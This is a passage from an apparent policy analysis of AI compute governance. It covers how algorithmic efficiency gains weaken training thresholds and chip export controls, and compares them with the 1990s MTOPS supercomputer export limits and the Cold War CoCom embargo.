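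So the same compute ratio gives the leader less time as progress speeds up. To stay a year ahead, the leader needs g times the rival's compute, which is 15 times in the slower case and 50 times in the faster one. But the leader still has ten times the rival's effective compute on every date. Whether faster progress hurts the leader depends on what the lead is for. A government that wants time to patch software before a rival can attack it is worse off with seven months than with ten, while one that only wants better systems than its rival's on any given day is no worse off.

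Chip denial is meant to widen the ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's, and if it does, the rival's lag grows. Suppose the leader starts with ten times the rival's compute, the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the rival's twofold, and efficiency rises tenfold a year for both. The lag begins at about nine months and lengthens by nearly three months every year. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, the lag would begin at about fifteen months and lengthen by nearly five months every year. Fast algorithmic progress therefore makes chip denial less effective, but the lag still grows.

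### The access effect and the performance effect

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) named the two consequences of cheaper training the access effect and the performance effect. They measure training cost in dollars, which reflects cheaper hardware as well as better methods. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The access effect is that more people can then afford a classifier that good. Anyone who still spends $1,000 gets a better one, which is the performance effect.

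Both effects come from the same improvement, so cheaper training does not by itself close the gap between large and small spenders. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The large investor reaches a given capability first, followed by the company and then the individual. Heim and Pilz add in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that by the time the company has a dangerous capability, the large investor may have a more dangerous one.

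They conclude that the largest spenders will usually reach dangerous capabilities first. Overseeing those few companies can therefore address the most severe risks for a time, which is the best argument for a high threshold. Heim and Pilz call the interval before others catch up the "critical period", when governments can prepare defences. This period may be short. If each year methods become ten times as efficient and hardware gives 1.3 times as much computation per dollar, a developer whose spending stays at a hundredth of the leader's current level will match the leader's current capabilities in about 1.8 years.

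Leaders do not always discover dangerous capabilities first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help somebody design a biological weapon. Such a model would fall far below every general compute threshold now in force. A leader may also not notice that its model has a dangerous capability until after the model is released to the public.

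The argument rests on three simplifying assumptions: budgets stay fixed, everyone gets the same improvements, and developers can use only models they train themselves. The first two probably understate the leaders' advantage, since leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others and now keep many of their methods secret. The third overstates it, because a company can publish a model's parameters or a spy can steal them.

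### Whether rivals have the same methods

The lag formula also assumes equally good methods. Mertens and colleagues tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split the differences in MMLU-Pro scores into the parts that training compute, release date and developer could explain, and a remainder specific to each model.

Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as a typical small developer did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Compared with these differences, a tenfold shortage of compute looks manageable, because a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and methods ten times as efficient would match the leader.

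These advantages matter most among smaller models. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The increase in compute from Llama 2 70B, the top scorer at the start of the period, to GPT-4.5, the top scorer at the end, more than accounted for the improvement between them. GPT-4.5 was less efficient than its developer and date would predict, but its scale made up for that.

The compute figures for the largest closed models are outside estimates, and Mertens and colleagues admit they are shaky, but compute remained the main factor when they left those models out. The efficiency estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are also too imprecise to distinguish these companies from small developers, and the study excludes reasoning models, which now lead the field. Despite these limits, the study offers a good deal of evidence that somebody can reproduce last year's capabilities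 on a small budget, but none that a clever rival can stay level at the frontier that way.

### Improvements that favour large runs

Algorithmic improvements that help more at larger scales would strengthen the leader, who trains the largest models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale. At the rate they found, if two developers both switched from the LSTM to the Transformer and one had ten times the other's compute, the gap between them would widen from 10-fold to about 24-fold, measured in the LSTM compute each would have needed for the same performance.

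The same experiments suggest that a cap on training would last longer than the usual rates imply. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an extrapolation from them for 2017 to 2025, in which efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose compute grew with the field and about every 13 months for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in 3.6 years instead of just under two. Almost all of the gain at 10^18 FLOP came from the switch to the Transformer. Forethought concludes that a hard limit on the size of training runs would work better than people had assumed, so the case for also banning research into algorithms is weaker.

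The 24-fold gap doesn't make a rival's lag longer than the formula gives, because the gap is relative to the LSTM, which nobody at the frontier uses. Once both developers have Transformers, the smaller one needs ten times its present compute to match the larger, as before, and if both budgets grow at the same pace, the lag in months doesn't change. Scale-dependence does hurt a rival whose compute has stopped growing, because that rival misses the gains that come only with larger budgets. A new method whose gains depend on scale would also favour the leader when it arrived, but nobody knows when the next one will come.

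Better data may not favour large runs. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that improvements in public training text mattered more than the changes in models between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a recent open model, over roughly the same years. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped small runs but hurt very large ones. If much of the recent progress is like this, small developers have gained at least as much as large ones.

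Other evidence suggests that efficiency gains favour the leaders. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts designs with a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought points to two studies in which the gain was still rising with scale. The studies disagree about its size, as one found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Reinforcement learning may also favour the leaders, because it seems to work badly on models below a certain size. A model has to succeed sometimes before a developer can reward its successes.

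### When being ahead stops mattering

A leader can keep its compute advantage and still lose most of the benefit. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that returns to compute diminish so steeply that models with small budgets will eventually perform almost as well as the best. The same group qualified this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which showed that whether this gap closes depends on how one measures performance.

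They compare a developer whose effective compute grows by a factor of b each year with one whose effective compute grows by a smaller factor a. Let P(C) be the performance that compute C produces. The gap after t years, from a common starting point C0, is

P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0)

If P has an upper limit, as a test score does, both developers approach that limit and the gap between them shrinks to zero. If P has no upper limit, the gap closes only when P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

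The same model can look different on the two kinds of measure. Under the scaling law Fogelson and colleagues use, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the compute, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute makes about 1.4 times as many errors. If the rival's error rate is 10%, the leader's is 7%, and a user would notice the difference. At 1% and 0.7%, the difference doesn't matter for many purposes. But if a long task fails whenever any step fails, the leader can still complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as the rival can, however good both models become.

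The value of a policy meant to keep a dangerous capability from a rival depends largely on whether the harm comes from reaching a threshold or from having a lead. Guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure is mostly a threshold problem. Once a model can do it reliably, a better model adds little, and compute controls can only delay the day when others have such a model. A lead matters more in attacking a defended network, as it does in chess, where an engine on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion but still loses to a better engine.

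Fogelson and colleagues add that convergence can take a long time and that the gap on a bounded measure widens before it narrows. Their result concerns the distant future and gives no date, so it does not settle whether export controls are worth having for the next five years.

### Whether scarce compute also slows discovery

So far r and g have been fixed numbers. But researchers need compute to find better methods, so a limit on compute might slow the progress that undermines the limit. This effect matters most for a verified cap, which would bind everyone. It matters less for a threshold, which restricts nobody's experiments, and for chip denial, because the denied state can borrow methods that others publish.

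*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure this. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he went back to the original paper, added up the operations its experiments used, and worked out how much hardware the researchers had.

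| Innovation | Total operations | Hardware, in Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | Less than 0.1 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips (2019) | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer (2022) | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | 1 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words at once (2024) | 4 × 10^23 | Unknown |

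A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations. Most of these are quicker ways to do the same mathematics, so the researchers could show that the result was right without training a whole model. Some still needed hundreds of chips for a short time.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various limits. About half would have been possible under a cap on total operations equal to the amount used to train GPT-2, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s. Both caps are extremely strict. He concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough chips for this kind of work.

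The count gives every innovation equal weight, although some were worth much more than others. The Transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, and the experiments behind it used less than a millionth of 10^26 FLOP, so any plausible cap would have allowed them. The GPT-2 cap would have blocked the Chinchilla correction, but that was worth much less. On this evidence, the caps look even weaker than the figure of one half suggests.

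However, Barnett counted only published experiments. Researchers try many ideas that fail, and a promising idea usually needs further tests in larger models before a company will risk an expensive run on it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on how many ideas "look good at small scale" and then disappoint at large scale. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without much compute could overlook it. Barnett's catalogue also leaves out closed laboratories and everything developers do after pre-training. Researchers short of compute would also stop failing experiments sooner and look for methods that suit small models.

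The compute needed for experiments has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a meaningful number of operations. Barnett calculates that if this growth continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level could slow research noticeably, and it would still be 10 to 100 times below what frontier developers used in 2025.

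The results of economic models of AI research depend on the same uncertainty. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that laboratories can easily replace research compute with more research labour in its basic model, but can hardly do so at all when the model includes experiments that must keep pace with the size of frontier models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experimental compute, an assumption the paper calls contestable. Under that assumption, it finds that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete.

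A cap would probably do little to stop people from finding new ideas, but more to stop them from learning which ideas work at scale. It would slow r somewhat, though nobody can yet estimate with confidence by how much.

### Capability bought at inference

Everything above counts training compute. Developers can also raise capability with extra inference, which the thresholds leave out, and Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

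effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP. The developer would be below the European and American thresholds with a system that performs like models well above them.

The factor of 0.7 is rough. The studies behind it equate a tenfold increase in inference with anything from a 3-fold to a 10-fold increase in training. The factor also varies by task, because extra inference helps most with mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can check the answer or a person would need a long time to think, and little with quick judgements or recall. Many techniques reach a limit beyond which more inference achieves nothing. Developers have been raising that limit, and by early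 2025 OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Fogelson and colleagues nevertheless report sharply diminishing returns in the length of software tasks that models can complete.

A legislature could count inference compute toward the threshold, but the total would depend on what each user did with the model, which the developer cannot know in advance. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. Most serious models now fit that description, so this would be close to lowering the threshold for everyone.

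Heavy inference still requires chips. A company that has just trained a frontier model can use the same chips to run many copies of it at once, millions by one estimate from Dario Amodei. If each copy needs 100 times the inference, the company can run only a hundredth as many. Someone who uses heavy inference to evade a threshold therefore gets the higher capability for only a small number of tasks. That might be enough to find a serious flaw in widely used software, but not to run an economy or an army.

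So the same development that weakens thresholds also lets chip denial restrict the use of models as well as their training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about four units of inference compute for every unit of training compute, and predicts that the share of inference will rise. A rival short of chips could train a capable model and still be unable to use it widely. Stolen or published parameters are also less useful to someone who lacks the computing power to run them. A verified cap is harder to enforce, because inference, unlike a large training run, doesn't have to happen in one place. A state could spread it over many ordinary data centres, which inspectors looking for the largest sites would miss.

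The expense of heavy inference is also temporary. If the price of a given result keeps falling tenfold a year, a task that takes 10,000 times the usual inference today will cost, in about four years, what an ordinary task costs now.

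## The earlier attempt to control computers by speed

The United States has controlled computing power before, and technical progress kept undermining that control too. From the early 1990s until 2006, it used a single performance number, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide which computers needed an export licence. Officials had to keep raising the limit as ordinary computers caught up with it. A limit on AI training instead has to be lowered as algorithms improve.

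### How officials rated a computer

Until the mid-1980s, Western governments used CoCom, a committee that coordinated technology embargoes from 1949 to 1994, to control nearly every computer sold to communist states. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) explain in *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, that personal computers made such broad control impossible because factories around the world were making millions of them. The Commerce Department lifted controls on the first models in January 1985.

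Supercomputers remained controllable for longer. Johnston (1998) points out in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the early ones were large, few and dependent on the maker's support, so a country could hardly acquire and run one in secret. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main producers, agreed to control sales to other countries as well, initially using a list of about ten named machines. Manufacturers found this unpublished arrangement arbitrary. In 1990 CoCom adopted a formula called composite theoretical performance, and a year later the two governments used it to define a supercomputer as any machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more.

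An exporter calculated the rating from the hardware specifications, without running a program. The formula took the number of operations each processor could complete per second and adjusted it for word length, the number of binary digits the processor handles at once. It then combined the processors' ratings, with some allowance for the efficiency lost when they work together. An Intel 386, a desktop processor of the 1980s, rated about 6 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). A Cray C90 supercomputer with 16 processors rated about 21,000.

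CoCom's members deliberately left software out of the rating because they wanted one simple measure for every kind of machine. Two computers with the same rating therefore counted as equal, even if one had too little memory for the work that worried officials.

Sales above the limit needed an individual licence. A supercomputer's buyer might also have to accept round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded how people used the machine, and restrictions on who had access to it. In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) reformed the system by sorting countries into four tiers. Sales to close allies in Tier 1 needed no licence. Sales to Tier 2, which included South America and much of South-East Asia, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan and had separate limits for military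 and civilian buyers. Applications to sell to Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, were likely to be refused.

In 1997 Congress also required exporters to give ten days' notice before shipping a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and required officials to check afterwards where it had gone. The president could raise the threshold only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months.

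### The limit from 1991 to 2006

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces most of the changes. The Federal Register (1994), where the US government publishes its rules, records the rise to 260 MTOPS, and the Federal Register (2000) records the end of the separate limit for military buyers. *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993), from the trade newsletter HPC Select News, gives the earlier licence-free level as 12.5 MTOPS and compares it to a home computer costing about $1,000.

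| Date | What the level applied to | MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | Definition of a supercomputer | 195 |
| September 1993 | Licence-free exports to most countries, previously 12.5 | 194 |
| September 1993 | Definition of a supercomputer, as announced | 2,000 |
| February 1994 | Definition of a supercomputer, as adopted | 1,500 |
| February 1994 | Licence-free exports to nearly all countries | 260 |
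| January 1996 | Tier 3, military and civilian buyers | 2,000 and 7,000 |
| August 1999 | Tier 3, military and civilian buyers | 6,500 and 12,300 |
| February 2000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | 20,000 |
| October 2000 | Tier 3, all buyers | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Tier 3, all buyers | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | Tier 3, all buyers | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | New formula replaces MTOPS | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

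The supercomputer definition rose less in 1994 than President Clinton had announced, because Japan objected to 2,000 and would accept no more than 1,500. After that, the limits climbed quickly. The one for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold between January 1996 and March 2002, doubling about every 15 months. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) gave "rapid technological advances in computing capability" as the reason for the sixth revision, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) used the same words for the next one.

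In January 2001, President Clinton said he supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the 1997 law required it.

### Ordinary machines and clusters

McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Any of them would have counted as a supercomputer ten years earlier, and the faster ones exceeded the 1996 limit for civilian sales to China. Officials ended up setting the limit to match the computers already on sale. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the launch of Intel's Itanium processor. One Itanium rated 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them rated 190,000, which became the new limit.

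The limits were also hard to enforce because customers could upgrade some machines themselves. By 1995 companies such as Silicon Graphics were selling workstations with room for dozens of processors. A customer could buy one with few enough processors to stay below the limit, then add more later without telling the manufacturer. Dealers handled many of the sales, thousands of the machines were already in use, and second-hand ones came onto the market after two or three years. A Defense Department study warned that a buyer could declare a computer below 7,000 MTOPS and then add parts rated under 2,000, which nobody had to report. A congressional committee on China, chaired by Christopher Cox, repeated the warning in *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*.

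Buyers could also join ordinary machines into a cluster, using standard networks and free software that no government could restrict. Data moved between a cluster's machines 10 to 100 times less efficiently than inside an integrated supercomputer, so clusters did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and badly on weather prediction, where the pieces have to keep exchanging results. Still, about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programmes that Goodman and colleagues examined could do their work on clusters or networks of machines that governments could not control. By 2006 Chinese clusters built from commodity parts were among the 500 fastest computers in the world.

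The formula made matters worse. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors performed very fast for sound and video, and so overstated their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also understated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and which mattered more for national security. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office under a new name, switched to a formula called adjusted peak performance:

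adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. With the limit at 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other machine above 2.5 trillion. The new measure was a better guide to military value, but its limit became outdated in the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit in 2011, and its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016) raised it again.

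### Diverted machines and the dispute over exports

Some American computers reached weapons laboratories anyway. After Washington refused several requests to supply computers for Russian nuclear work, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines without the required licences. It installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre, which opened in the same town in 1999. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer to a Chinese army weapons institute in Changsha without a licence. The computer was back in the United States by the end of that year.

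Opponents of looser controls blamed Clinton's October 1995 decision to raise the limits. The chairman of the Senate Subcommittee on International Security, Proliferation, and Federal Services said at a hearing that the decision had cut the number of individual supercomputer licences by almost 90%. With fewer applications to read, officials had fewer chances to notice a suspicious buyer. But the reported Russian and Chinese purchases broke the rules that remained, so a lower limit would not necessarily have prevented them. Better checks might have helped. China allowed no inspections after delivery until 1998, and by January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 end-use inspections.

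Manufacturers argued that controls on widely available machines only gave sales to foreign competitors, and that export revenue paid for the research that kept American technology ahead. In 1993 they lobbied the White House for six weeks and got the speed thresholds they had asked for. HPC Select News expected the change to free some $24 billion of exports from licensing. Stephen Bryen, an advocate of tight controls, called the loosening a "prescription for proliferation".

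The revenue argument was weak for China, which bought only about 3% of American computer exports in 2004. Applications for licences to export computer equipment, technology and software to China came to just $35 million that year, but that figure is a poor guide to the cost of a stricter limit because most computers no longer needed a licence. The government's case for each increase was also weak. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) found that officials had relied on what was already available, without working out which military uses each level would help to prevent.

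### The test Goodman and colleagues proposed

Goodman and colleagues wanted a method that anyone could repeat and check. They started from three premises: some important military work needs powerful computers, hostile countries are able to do that work, and governments can control the computers. If all three hold, a range of limits makes sense.

A limit on computer speed is defensible only within a range. The bottom of the range is the fastest machine that governments cannot control or that the countries of concern already have. A limit below this burdens sellers without stopping anyone. The top is the least computing power needed for the feared applications that those countries cannot yet run, because a higher limit would allow the sale of machines that can run them.

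Goodman and colleagues estimated the bottom from each machine's size, price, sales channels, ease of upgrading and number in use, assuming that popular models escaped control about two years after launch. They estimated the top by asking people who ran military applications for the smallest computer that would do the job, and looking up its rating. In mid-1995 the bottom was between 4,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. One group of feared applications required at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, required at least about 10,000.

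A defensible range for the limit existed in 1995, but it was narrow and about to close unless officials gave up on controlling the applications at 7,000 MTOPS. Clinton's October 1995 changes were based largely on *Building on the Basics*, according to Georgia Tech's record of the study. GAO summarised the study as finding that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and become less and less effective, and 7,000 became the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3. The limit for military buyers was 2,000, well below the bottom of the range, so by this test it could not keep much from them. Goodman and colleagues allowed that a low limit might still be useful for triggering a closer look at a sale, which is close to the first-filter argument for AI thresholds.

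The study also acknowledged that building a first-generation nuclear weapon and breaking many codes took less computing power than anyone could already buy freely. In 1998 a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past", because few applications clearly satisfied all three premises.

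Goodman and colleagues had already included better algorithms in their analysis. They observed that the computing power a given application needs falls over time as algorithms and software improve, and noted a common claim that scientists with poor hardware compensate with better methods. The top of the range therefore fell while the bottom rose, and only new, more demanding applications could keep the range from closing.

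### Applying the test to AI training

For AI, the bottom of the range is the largest training run that somebody could complete without the authorities being able to find or prevent it. The top is the training compute that a feared capability needs. If U is the top, L is the bottom, r is the yearly fall in the compute needed and h is the yearly growth in what a hidden group of chips can do, the range closes after

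t = ln(U/L) / ln(r × h)

years. Suppose the capability needs 10^26 FLOP and nobody can keep track of groups of 100 Nvidia A100 chips, which could perform about 10^24 FLOP in a year at full speed. If h is 1.3, the range closes in 1.8 years when r is 10 and in 3.4 years when r is 3. With r at 10, better methods do about nine-tenths of the closing. For supercomputers, faster hardware did most of it.

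The result matters most for a verified cap, because once the range has closed, no agreed limit can both cover the capability and remain enforceable. A legal threshold could still serve as a first filter.

The test fits chip denial badly, even though chip denial looks most like the old export controls. Many military tasks of the 1990s had a deadline. A ship's computer has to detect an incoming missile within seconds, so a slower machine may be useless. A training run can take months, and a developer with slower chips can use more of them or wait longer. No chip speed therefore separates countries that can train a given model from those that cannot. The better measure of chip denial is how much it reduces the rival's total compute.

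James A. Lewis, a former official, makes the strongest argument from the MTOPS record against today's controls. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) listed him as its contact for that year's increase in the MTOPS limit. In *H200*, an essay named after an Nvidia chip, he argues that buyers can again combine weaker chips, that governments will again have to keep updating the limit, and that controls again encourage China to build its own industry.

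The record clearly supports Lewis on combining weaker parts and on constant updating, but is less clear on rival industries. India built its own supercomputers after receiving a Cray under conditions that kept its scientists away from the machine. But by 1995 most Russian, Chinese and Indian machines had fallen behind Western ones that anybody could buy. Imperfect controls can also be worthwhile. Goodman and colleagues considered controls successful when an adversary got the technology late and at much greater cost.

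### A limit that has to come down

As hardware got faster, officials raised the MTOPS limit because they could no longer control the machines below the new level. With each increase, they also gave up trying to prevent the military work those machines could do. A limit on AI training has to fall as algorithms improve if it is to keep covering the same capability. It can fall only until it reaches runs too small to control, and then governments would have to give up trying to control that capability too.

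The direction also affects who complains. When an MTOPS limit became outdated, companies lost sales and complained to the president, but according to Goodman and colleagues, the government usually put off a review until industry pressure had built up. When a training threshold becomes outdated, the developers who escape it have no reason to object. Those above it have a reason to ask for a higher one, and their number grows each year as training budgets increase. A legislature that lowered the threshold would subject more firms to the law, so it could expect opposition rather than the applause the Clinton administration received for raising the MTOPS limits.

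Automatic adjustment would avoid some of this. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and recommended an index instead. Officials could have tied such an index to chip performance, which manufacturers publish. An index for AI would have to follow algorithmic progress, and estimates of that progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. After two years, the adjusted threshold could be anywhere from 1/9 to 1/3,600 of the original.

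## What the Cold War embargo and Soviet copying achieved

The speed limits on exported computers were part of a wider embargo that the United States and its allies ran through CoCom for 45 years. Supporters and critics of today's chip controls both cite the embargo because it is the longest example of rich countries trying to hold back a rival's technology. The Soviet Union stayed behind in computing throughout, but people still disagree about how much the embargo contributed. The Soviet economy was bad at using new technology, and the Soviet computer industry chose to copy Western machines, which kept it a step behind the companies it copied.

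### How CoCom worked

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was based on a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty, which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*). It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Their delegates met regularly in Paris and drew up shared lists of goods and technologies to keep from communist states. Many of the items were dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines.

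Selling a listed item to the Soviet bloc required unanimous approval, so any member could block a sale. The United States did so most often, according to *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks, 2023).

Each government enforced the lists under its own laws, and those laws had gaps. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written by a panel that advised the Pentagon, noted that some members could restrict products but not technical data. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, add that only the United States controlled re-exports, so a machine in a neutral country could often be shipped onward. Because CoCom had no penalties of its own, the panel wanted Washington to withhold technology from any member that let it leak.

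A member that wanted to sell a listed item could also ask for an exception. It had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. As relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them guide their ballistic missiles. As Washington asked for more exceptions, the other members did too.

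In *Computers for China*, Gong (2025) traces this bargaining through the archives of several governments. In October 1968 the American delegation told CoCom that no computer on its list should go to China, because computers could improve nuclear warheads and missile accuracy. Japan refused to tighten its controls. Britain was paying about half the cost of private research into high-performance computers and wanted customers for the machines. From 1969 CoCom licensed 42 items more strictly for China than for the Soviet Union, and by March 1975 only computers were still treated this way. Gong concludes that CoCom, which was set up to restrict trade, had become the place where rival sellers agreed on how to expand it.

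### Longer lists and weaker discipline

CoCom's members generally wanted a narrow embargo that left ordinary trade alone. Lind and Mastanduno explain that the embargo lists grew anyway because civilian industry supports military power, so almost any advanced product can look like a military one after the fact. Officials had considered the Western equipment in the Soviet truck plant on the Kama River harmless until the plant's trucks carried troops into Afghanistan in 1979. American presidents also used export controls to punish Soviet conduct unrelated to technology, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, which annoyed allies who had agreed only to a military embargo.

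Domestic politics also favoured stricter controls. Members of Congress who distrusted détente publicised sales that seemed to have helped the Soviet military, which made officials cautious about approving exports. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

Long control lists take a lot of staff time. In the mid-1970s the American export office received more than 200 licence applications a day. Only 20 to 25 of them concerned communist countries, and the office dealt with about a third of those within three weeks. The Defense Science Board complained that officials gave the sale of a finished product as much attention as a deal to teach a Soviet factory how to make it.

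In the best-known breach, in the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that CoCom plainly prohibited. Norway's trade ministry recorded its part of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's recorded the machines as older models that CoCom's lists did not cover. The suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site from 1982 to 1984. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track.

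Toshiba had at first turned the Soviet buyers down, but it reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French government later defended those sales partly by saying that CoCom didn't work very well. Marks cites an estimate that the Pentagon might have to spend as much as $8 billion on new ways of tracking submarines. In 1988 Congress shut Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg out of the American market for three years. According to Galeev and Sastry, however, Washington let most evasions pass, including some that directly helped Soviet missile design.

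### Estimates of the Western lead

If the embargo worked, it left Soviet technology further behind the West than it would otherwise have been. Nobody could observe what would have happened without the embargo, so officials estimated the West's lead and argued about how much of it the embargo had produced.

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. That figure is for the whole lead, including whatever part would have existed without controls.

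The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gave more alarming estimates. It put the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and only four to six years a decade later. Lind and Mastanduno trace these estimates to the Farewell documents, papers that an engineer from the KGB's technology directorate had given to the West. The Pentagon attributed most of the Soviet gain to more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, which the Soviets had acquired over about ten years, some of it legally. But it didn't show how it calculated the two figures, so a reader can't tell whether they compare the best laboratory samples or chips in routine production.

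Six months earlier, the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) had clearly defined the lag as the years between the first delivery of an American civilian product and the first delivery of its Soviet equivalent. By that measure, Soviet microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's main calculations, were also four to six years behind. Yet the CIA expected the American lead to grow by one to three years in every major computer technology by 1986, and said that counting quantity and quality would add several more years. Its dates for Soviet copies of four successive Intel chips also show no steady catching up. The lag was five years for the 8080A, seven for the 8085, six for the 8086 and four for the 8088.

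Other estimates of the Soviet lag also varied. A 1983 intelligence estimate, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind in general and up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing. In 1987, a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated a lead of five to ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

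| Estimate | What it covers | Western or American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2 to 5 years |
| Intelligence estimate, 1983 | Technology available for future weapons | About 5 years, but up to 15 in some areas of computing |
| CIA, March 1985 | First delivery of equivalent civilian computers and parts | From 3 years for internal memory to more than 10 for magnetic storage |
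| Office of the Secretary of Defense, September 1985 | Microelectronics | 4 to 6 years, down from 10 to 12 in the mid-1970s |
| National Academy of Sciences panel, 1987 | Technology in general | 5 to 10 years |

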